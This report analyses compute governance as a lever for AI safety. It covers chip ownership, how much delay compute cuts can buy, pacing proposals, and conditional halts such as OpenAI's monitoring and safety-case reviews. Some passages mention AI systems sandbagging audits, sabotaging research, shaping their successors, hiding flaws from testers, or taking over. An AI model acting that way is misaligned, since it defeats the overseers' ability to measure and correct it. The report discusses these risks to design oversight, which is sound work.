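# The place of compute governance in theories of change for AI safety

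## What is the compute lever, and what would AI safety use it for?

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Governments already decide which foreign buyers may have the most powerful AI chips. Many proposals in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, would also have governments register large clusters, cap the size of training runs, or shut down a data center in an emergency. These proposals all rely on the compute lever, which is the ability of one or more governments to influence AI development by monitoring, allocating or cutting off compute.

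### How to measure compute

Training builds or improves a model, and inference runs a finished one, for instance to answer a user's question. Both require enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations, called FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the chip commonly used as a yardstick, has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that produces many of the public estimates on this subject. Running at a third of that speed, 100,000 H100s would perform roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

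Figures for real training runs are less complete. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its large model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that the run used around twice the FLOP of OpenAI's GPT-4. The largest run Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000. Public data on closed models have been thin since early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so outsiders can only estimate the size of today's largest runs by extrapolating. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010.

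Researchers add up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic performance, but inference also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the total peak performance of all AI chips sold to date rose 2.6-fold, while their estimated capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks on their own) rose 4.6-fold. These figures come from *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's estimates. The inference estimates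 come from a model, and in a check on one real AI system, a recent Nvidia chip reached only about half the predicted throughput. Still, a regulator who counted only H100-equivalents could badly underestimate how many AI agents the world can run.

### Who has the chips

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of these were in operation, assuming new chips take one quarter to install; a two-quarter lag would lower the estimate to 12 million. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The growth of new supply has slowed since the surge of 2023. Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor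 of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

Five American "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's calculations. Google alone owned a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes just over 5 percent to all Chinese companies combined. That figure excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI separately estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would account for most of China's AI compute.

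AI compute is distributed somewhat differently by location than by ownership, since a company can build abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The American share of new compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same research.

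OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use to train and run their models. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 | Google |
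| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 | 0.6–0.7 | SpaceX |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, under 40 percent of the roughly 16 million in operation. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and uses such as selecting advertisements and posts on social media. A measure that applies to AI chips in general therefore mostly affects people who are not building frontier models. That may change, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

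Within a lab, too, final training runs can be a small share of total compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025. Epoch AI's earlier work found that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments, and the rest to final training runs. If the pattern held in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute. A rule that counts only the FLOP of those runs leaves out most of the lab's compute use.

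### Why compute is easier to govern than other inputs

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons to intervene through compute. Frontier AI needs huge amounts of it. Large clusters are physical and hard to conceal. Governments can withhold chips more easily than algorithms or datasets, which anyone with a copy can duplicate. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, the supply chain involves few companies. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia's designs account for about 60 percent of total AI computing power, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

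Scarcity adds to the leverage for now, because a buyer who loses access to the main suppliers can't easily find chips elsewhere. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, chip production became a binding constraint on building AI data centers in 2026, and new manufacturing capacity takes years to add.

All five properties hold only up to a point. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three in*, reports more than 60 very large AI data centers in operation or under construction in July 2026, a number that inspectors could plausibly visit. But the sites that Epoch AI tracks publicly hold only a minority of the world's AI compute. Counting chips is also much easier than finding out what they are doing. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns 4.3 to 5.9 million H100-equivalents, which is a fairly narrow range. Google DeepMind's share of the working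 fleet could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, and Epoch AI says that this part of its estimate involves guesswork.

Withholding chips from a developer doesn't necessarily cut off its access to compute, because it can rent the use of chips it isn't allowed to buy. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, an interview on American chip policy, estimates that rented capacity supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute.

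### The chain from chips to safety

A theory of change sets out the chain of causes that should lead from an action to a goal, with the assumption at each link. Charities and aid agencies use the device to find the point where a well-meant program could fail. For compute the goal is a lower risk of catastrophe from AI, and any strategy has to get through five links:

1. **See the chips.** The authority knows where enough of the compute is and, for some purposes, what kind of work it is doing.
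2. **Control them.** It can deny, limit or cut off their use, including chips that sit abroad or that someone has hidden.
3. **Change what developers do.** Developers respond by delaying or dropping the dangerous work. They might instead move it, or get the same result from fewer chips, since algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a given amount of training compute yields) rises as methods improve.
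4. **Gain time or assurance.** Dangerous systems arrive later than they otherwise would, or rivals have good grounds to believe that the other side is keeping its word.
5. **Use it to lower risk.** Someone spends the extra time on safety research, laws or negotiations that would not have happened anyway, or the assurance lets governments drop a race they would otherwise have run.

A chain like this is less likely to hold than any single link. If each link had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about one time in three. That figure is not an estimate, because the links are not independent (a government that controls most chips has presumably found them) and a weak link may reduce the benefit without eliminating it. But the arithmetic shows how someone can find every step of a compute plan plausible and still doubt the plan.

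The figures on ownership and use relate almost entirely to whether a government could see and control compute. They are decent evidence that a determined American government could do both for most of the world's AI compute. We can't tell from them whether developers would then behave more safely, or whether anyone would use a delay well.

### Four uses of the lever

Buying time means postponing dangerous capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. It depends least on the first link, because a government that restricted the supply of new chips would slow the growth of everyone's compute even if it didn't know what anyone was running. It depends more on the later links. Developers must not make up for the lost compute with better methods, and the months gained must be put to good use, or the same danger will only arrive later.

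Pacing means deliberately controlling when AI systems above a given capability are developed, and a pause is its extreme case. A conditional halt is a stop agreed in advance that takes effect when a stated danger sign appears, such as a model passing a test for some hazardous skill. Restricting chip sales is too slow for this, because the 16 million H100-equivalents already running would carry on. Enforcers need to be able to control existing data centers at short notice and see enough of the work there to know that it has stopped. A conditional halt also requires a person or body able to recognize the danger sign in time, which can't be done by counting chips. If factories keep producing chips during the halt, the unused stock could speed up development once it ends, a problem called compute overhang.

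Compute governance could also help rivals verify that each is keeping an agreement. Inspectors would need a much more complete view of each party's compute than other uses require, because a party that means to cheat will hide hardware, known as undeclared compute. In principle, they would need no power over anyone's chips, since each party can switch off its own machines. The smuggling estimate gives a sense of how hard hidden hardware is to track. Compute comparable to SpaceXAI's entire holdings reached China unofficially under export controls that the United States was trying to enforce, and researchers can't say whether the true amount was half that or more than double.

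Differential slowing aims to slow dangerous AI work more than safety work and ordinary use. It is the most appealing use of the compute lever and, on present evidence, the hardest to achieve, because all three use the same chips and an authority has to distinguish between their computations. The Scientific Advisory Board thinks it is possible, today or soon, to verify how much compute a developer has and how the developer divides it between training and inference. This would help to spare ordinary users, who mostly need inference. But it would not distinguish experiments on making models safer from experiments on making them more capable, and the Board thinks current techniques are inadequate for reliably verifying a model's inner workings to an outside party.

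### What exists and what is still a proposal

Two kinds of rules are in force. Export licenses govern who may receive advanced chips, and the US government is still expanding them. ChinaTalk describes a rule that adds license requirements for five countries and caps the compute that Chinese firms may rent. Legal thresholds, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, impose duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Export licenses give governments control over some buyers' access to compute. Thresholds mainly give regulators more visibility into AI development and call for precautions, but they don't take chips away from developers who cross them.

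Nearly everything else is still only a proposal. In the reporting scheme the Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would check for that notice before granting access to a large cluster. Governments could later turn this into a licensing system. The Board considers it technically feasible but does not address the politics.

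Other proposals would build the check into the hardware. Some would fit existing data centers with tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips. More ambitious designs would build verification into the next generation of chips, so that an operator could prove what a computation was without revealing its contents. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, already allows a limited version of this, though the Board doubts that it would withstand every state-level attack. Experts disagree about the full version. The optimists cited by the Board expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists think it is impossible.

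If the world's stock of compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a mechanism built into every new chip would cover about 60 percent of it after one year and 85 percent after two. But even on the optimistic view, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would lack the mechanism for as long as they worked. Those chips amount to more than three times the compute the five leading developers were using at the time.

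## When does slowing AI through compute buy useful time?

The delay from a loss of compute is the time developers need to grow back to where they were. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Suppose, for illustration, that a government removes 90% of that compute at once and growth then continues at the same rate. Developers would need a tenfold increase to recover, which would take ln 10 / ln 5 years, or about 17 months, and every later milestone would slip by the same amount.

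Developers also learn to do more with each FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year regardless of the cut, effective compute (training compute multiplied by efficiency) grows 15-fold a year, and the delay shrinks to ln 10 / ln 15 years, about 10 months.

| One-off cut in training compute | Delay, efficiency constant | Delay, efficiency tripling each year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 3 months |
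| 90% | 17 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 34 months | 20 months |

Very severe cuts in compute delay AI less than one might expect, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the factor by which compute is reduced. Going from a 90 percent cut to a 99 percent cut only doubles the delay.

If compute growth slows permanently, the gap between the slowed and original trends keeps widening. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this using the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation group METR of the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. In the model, the horizon depends on effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of algorithms, and algorithms improve at a rate set by the compute that developers spend on experiments. Slower compute growth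 therefore also slows algorithmic progress, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

They apply this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that can do month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, it would arrive seven years later than on the simple trend, because more of the progress needed would come after compute growth slows.

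Under the same model, if the cut in the worked example also removes nine tenths of the compute for experiments, algorithms fall behind too, and the delay gradually rises from 10 months towards 17. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give some independent reason to expect this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, where they find that the largest past efficiency gains grew with the scale of compute. But the direct evidence for the time-horizon model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, with some leveling off at the top. They don't consider this decisive. They also assume that compute, not research labor, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a future in which AI researchers improve AI quickly on a fixed stock of chips.

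These figures all refer to compute for frontier training, not the world's total supply. Halving the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 would have left 8 million, still more than the five leading developers were using. If those developers could outbid everyone else, the cut might not have delayed them at all. Epoch AI thinks this slack could shrink within a few years, which would make the top labs' growth depend more directly on global chip production.

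### What the delay has to achieve

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays in some condition, from step risks, which come with each move to a new one. Nuclear war is a state risk, and two years of exposure carry about twice the danger of one. Building a much more capable AI system is a step risk, and the danger depends on how well prepared people are when they build it. Delay always adds state risk, but it reduces step risk only if safety research, security or institutions improve in the meantime.

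*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) summarizes a simple model by Binder in which the best time to go ahead is when the yearly percentage gain in the chance of a safe outcome has fallen to the yearly state risk. If the chance is 80 percent and the state risk is 1 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year adds more than 0.8 percentage points to the chance of a safe outcome.

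Bostrom asks what would be best for people alive today, who die of ordinary causes while waiting for the medicine that a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) might bring. He assumes they have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. On those numbers, launching it immediately is better for them than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97 percent. If safety improves over time, the best delay in his model is usually a few years at most. The best delay is shorter when safety improves very quickly, because the danger soon falls, and also when it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little.

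Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, is more favorable to delay in his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He objects to leaving out future generations, and he thinks Bostrom's implied death rate of 2.5 percent a year is too high. His own figures are 0.75 percent a year for individual deaths and 0.1 percent for existential catastrophes unrelated to AI. At these rates, a 17-month delay has to lower the danger of the step by roughly 0.14 percentage points to offset the added existential risk, or by 1.1 points to offset the individual deaths. With Bostrom's death rate, the second figure would be 3.6 points.

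Those thresholds are low for anyone who starts with a substantial estimate of AI risk. But whether a slowdown would meet them depends on how fast safety improves, which nobody has measured. Bostrom tries a range of rates, and Carlsmith relies on his judgment that gains of this size would be easy to get, at least for a few years.

A compute cut may also slow the safety progress it is meant to allow time for. Some safety research needs a great deal of compute, and a cut that removed nine tenths of every lab's chips would also affect safety teams, unless the rules reserved a share for their work. Carlsmith puts most of his hope in AI systems doing alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), which needs both capable models and the compute to run them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, would use the time to enhance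 human intelligence, so that smarter people can solve the problem. Carlsmith expects the biological versions of that plan to take more than a decade, so a delay of 10 to 17 months would hardly help it, though it could matter a lot for alignment research done by AI.

### How long one country can wait

A government that slows only its own developers has to consider how quickly rivals could catch up. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months. The group estimates that if the United States halted, China would take about a year to catch up. That is longer than the current lead because a halt would also slow Chinese developers, who make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that American labs discovered.

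Epoch AI's *Data Insights* offers a partial check on the lead. In October 2026, the best openly downloadable model on its index of cyber capabilities was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the score that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. That gap fits the group's range, but the comparison covers only one skill and leaves out unreleased models on both sides. The one-year estimate is harder to check because the United States has never halted.

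A 90% cut that applied only to American developers would have about the same effect as a halt of 10 to 17 months. A 10-month halt would use up most of the United States' one-year lead, and a 17-month halt would let China overtake it. The AI Futures Project nevertheless thinks that a year used wisely would reduce risk substantially. China might slow down too, and if it didn't, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. The group also points out that American companies are far from secure against theft by foreign states. A country gains little lead by racing to dangerous capabilities that are then stolen, so slowing down while improving security could leave it further ahead in those capabilities.

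The group judges that an agreement that included China could buy years, and potentially decades, because no rival would be catching up. This assumes that the agreement holds.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint, and his doubts

Carlsmith's case for what he calls capability restraint starts from the fact that safety work takes time. Some people accept that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing AI development, but still oppose slowing it. For those scenarios, he writes, their position amounts to "our plan is to die." He wants governments and companies at least to develop the ability to slow AI development if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

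Carlsmith also thinks people are too quick to treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if both hold back. You have reason to rush if your rival is rushing, but if your rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may well not be worth that. Both racing and holding back can therefore be stable, and which one results depends partly on what each country expects of the other. Carlsmith concedes that this doesn't hold if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because it may rush regardless and have no interest in an agreement.

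Carlsmith's doubts are mostly about the international level. He is more optimistic about regulation within one country, where an official body can review a company's safety evidence without passing its secrets to competitors. He sees no obvious neutral reviewer between rival countries. If a Chinese expert sat on the panel that evaluated an American system, the US government would assume that the algorithms had leaked, and any secret Chinese project could use them. Without a way to approve further development, the countries would have to stop all development indefinitely, which he considers hard to sustain and undesirable.

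Algorithmic progress worries Carlsmith more. He uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. At that rate, if the leading developer stood still, a secret project with a tenth of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments, though AI that automates research could speed it up. A small team working on better algorithms is also much harder for inspectors to find than a data center, and Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out such teams would be frightening in itself.

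He also fears that a global regime would concentrate power over AI in one project or one country, or that democracies would give up their lead to authoritarian states. Overall, he guesses that a large coalition could use compute to hold off the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he is much less confident about decades. He therefore rejects the view that people worried about AI should drop technical safety research and campaign only for a ban.

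### Compute overhang

Compute overhang can cancel some of the time gained during a halt. In a worst case, the world's stock of compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year during a two-year halt, and algorithmic efficiency still triples annually. By the end, the stock of chips would have grown about 11-fold and efficiency 9-fold, so the first training run afterwards, using the same share of the stock as before, could jump roughly 100-fold in effective compute. That jump equals about 20 months of ordinary progress at 15-fold a year, so the 24-month halt would have delayed a given capability by around 4 months.

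Researchers would still have had the two years to work on safety. But the next step would be far larger than any before it, and they would have had no intermediate systems to learn from.

The danger from compute that accumulates during a halt depends on what governments restrict and how long the halt lasts. Cutting chip production leaves no stockpile of chips, although better algorithms can still accumulate. Banning only training leaves the largest stockpile, because companies still have a reason to buy chips for running existing models, and could later use those chips for training. The AI Futures Project worries about unused compute mainly under long international agreements. If such an agreement collapsed, the compute could produce a very fast takeoff (the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts). The group proposes "mutually assured compute destruction,"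 under which both sides would lose their chips if the agreement ended. This would remove the stockpile, but governments would have to agree in advance to risk some of their most valuable infrastructure.

To avoid ending the slowdown all at once, Carlsmith would require developers to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, and would keep the restrictions in force afterwards. This addresses a planned ending, but it helps less if the agreement collapses and nobody is left to enforce the next standard.

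### Early or late

Even with no stockpile, people disagree about when a year of delay is worth most. Bostrom favors developing the most advanced systems quickly, then pausing before anyone deploys them widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after those systems exist, when researchers can test them directly and use their help. His model assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up the earlier period to reach those gains sooner. But the burst of progress is an assumption, and someone who expects an advanced system to hide its flaws from testers has little reason to accept it.

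The AI Futures Project agrees that slowing progress is more valuable late in takeoff, when the danger is greater and the AI systems available to help are smarter. It criticizes its own proposal, a fixed limit on research compute, because most of the added time would come at lower capability levels. But it also sees reasons to start early. Governments would learn how to slow AI development before they had to do it under pressure, and rivals would have less to steal. A government that plans to wait might also change its mind, or recognize the milestone it was waiting for only after AI had passed more dangerous ones.

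The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the automated coder milestone, when AI fully automates software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think starting aggressive pacing now would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or only weakly good. All of them support trying a moderate version immediately.

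A compute cut of a given size delays AI developers less when progress is faster. If effective compute were growing 100-fold a year during takeoff, and a cut removed nine tenths of it without slowing that growth, the cut would set developers back 6 months, compared with 10 months at today's pace. Those 6 months could still be worth more than 10 months today, but to get them, a government would have to act on chips already running in data centers as well as on new sales.

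## How could compute rules halt or slow risky AI research and leave other uses running?

One way to act on chips already in data centers is to leave them on and regulate what companies use them for. Two detailed sets of proposals followed "Pacing the Frontier," an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on July 28, 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." There were 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and later more than 1,300.

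The signatories worried that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted governments to be able to carry out a pause but left open how, and they didn't call for one, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

The AI Futures Project proposed four rules that the United States could impose on its own companies: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a ban on using recent models for AI research, and a ceiling on risk. The group would start with the pause, which is the simplest to enforce, and then choose between the minimum shares and the ban. It thinks auditors with about as much access as a trusted employee could enforce the rules without new hardware.

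### A pause that keeps customers connected

To enforce the pause, the government would allow companies to use their compute only for external inference, which means running models for outside customers. Any chips not needed for this would have to stand idle. Auditors would check that the customers were real and that no training was taking place. Frontier training would stop, while people and businesses could keep using existing models.

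Safety research on the companies' own chips would stop too, unless the government made an exception for it. The AI Futures Project would like such an exception but thinks it would complicate enforcement, because auditors would have to decide which experiments were really about safety. The project therefore sees the pause as a stopgap.

A company could get around the pause by collecting training data to use afterwards. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, and much of the computation goes into running the model to produce attempts. An outside firm could pay for these runs as an ordinary customer, grade the results and sell them back to the company as training data. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customer data and logs. Companies could also generate data before the pause began, and their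 engineers could keep making inference more efficient.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

A less drastic rule would let some frontier research continue. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for external inference and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish. Companies could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to outside nonprofits. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research, including training, experiments and running any AI systems that do the research.

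Suppose a company has 1 million H100-equivalents. It uses half to serve customers, in line with OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025, and a tenth of the rest for safety. The safety figure is only an assumption.

| Use | Before (H100-equivalents) | After (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| External inference | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Safety research | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| Capability research | 450,000 | 50,000 |

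Customers would get 40 percent more compute and safety researchers five times as much, while capability research would lose eight ninths of its chips. But the rule fixes percentages, so compute for capability research would still grow with the company's total. If that total grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's AI compute does, the 5 percent share would be back to 450,000 H100-equivalents after about 22 months.

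Some research also needs little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements in pretraining (the first and most general stage of training) used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such innovation much. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest efficiency gains grew with scale suggests that caps could slow it more. Barnett's list doesn't cover reinforcement learning, so it isn't enough to tell how much caps would slow the companies' current research.

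The government could raise the minimum shares if AI was still advancing too quickly. To measure the pace, auditors would test each company's unreleased models as well as check how it used its chips. A company might respond by training its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch this, either by training a model further on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, or by having AI systems review the company's research records for signs that it trained models to underperform.

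### Research with older models only

Instead of rationing chips, the government could limit how much AI contributes to AI research. Under the AI Futures Project's version, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A company could still spend most of its compute on research, but its newest models couldn't do the work. Customers could use those models right away, so the public would gain experience with a model before it helped build its successors. The rule would also delay models' ability to sabotage research or shape the next model to suit themselves.

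In the group's modeling, progress under this rule would be faster than under the minimum shares at lower capability levels and slower at higher ones, which suits the group's preference for slowing down late in takeoff. The rule would also have a larger effect if takeoff were fast. When effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a nine-month-old model is about 8-fold behind the newest one. If growth sped up to 100-fold a year, the gap would be about 32-fold. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly accelerate its own development would give up little by accepting the rule, because on that view it would change little.

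Auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI research. The group thinks auditors could learn to do this, but much of the coding involved resembles any other software work. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that it is also hard to say when training ends, so a company could keep updating an old model and claim that it still qualified. The commenter also worried that capabilities would build up for months without real-world evidence of whether the models were aligned.

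### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project would ideally have governments regulate risk directly. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government would require the company to keep the average estimate below a limit. Companies could choose how to comply, such as by slowing down or by switching to an AI design that was ten times less efficient but easier to oversee. A company that caught a model trying to influence its successor would have a strong reason to withdraw that model.

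In its example, the group assumes that a full-speed takeoff would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China, which for three companies means a limit of roughly 1 percent per company per month. If takeoff still lasts 18 months, three companies at that limit would run a combined risk of about 42 percent, consistent with the 40 percent estimate. But if pacing stretched takeoff to 30 months, the combined risk would be 60 percent, and the monthly limit would have to fall to about 0.6 percent to keep it at 40. A government that adopted a monthly limit would therefore have to tighten it as takeoff lengthened, or lose some of the benefit of slowing down.

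Nobody can yet estimate such risks nearly this precisely. The group acknowledges that companies would pressure assessors, and that a hostile government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. It thinks minimum compute shares are harder to abuse because they apply equally to everyone and violations are easier to prove. A monthly ceiling might also encourage companies to neglect safety research that takes years to produce results.

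All four rules depend on access that companies can't withdraw. The closest existing example is METR's employee-level access at Anthropic, which is voluntary. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog contrasted this with banking, where examiners have a legal right to enter. One reader argued that no current statute clearly lets the government allocate compute, and that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require pacing now, though it concedes that some of its proposals may require Congress to act. If the group's forecasts of automated coding between 2027 and 2030 are right, rules that take four years would come too late to serve their purpose.

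### Halts that depend on a trigger

Many AI companies already have voluntary versions of a conditional halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve and dates the first to September 2023. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model that could open up entirely new routes reaches the "Critical" level and also needs safeguards during development.

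Some triggers have to work within minutes. Under the monitoring system OpenAI described in August 2026, classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the system adds an estimated 20 percent to the inference compute that OpenAI monitors.

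On September 28, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposing that companies be required to produce structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but OpenAI considers them an aspiration for AI because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

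卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. One team argues that its run is safe, someone from another team writes a dissenting report, and the first team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If someone finds a new vulnerability that could invalidate a safety case, OpenAI has to begin pausing every run that relies on that case. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that by November 18 it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move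 to the next stage.

This procedure is demanding on paper, and the shift in the burden of proof matters, since a run can't continue just because nobody has shown it to be dangerous. But OpenAI itself collects the evidence, judges it and stops the run, so its competitors can't know how often a veto would hold under commercial pressure.

On November 30, OpenAI tried to address part of this problem in *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed that all leading developers should have to prove their safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would have to show that they could still monitor their models reliably. OpenAI favors measuring capability by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each actual next piece of text. A model with a perplexity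 of 10 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower number means better prediction.

Perplexity would be a weak trigger by itself. InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) says OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, and the company hasn't said who would enforce the limits.

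### A more cautious plan

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also supports a conditional approach but is less convinced that anyone should use it. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) find good evidence that AI companies are automating more of their research, but much less evidence about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. In August 2026, Epoch AI's measurements still showed no recent acceleration, although Anthropic's suggested a steeper trend with its latest models. In a shorter version of the paper, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks.

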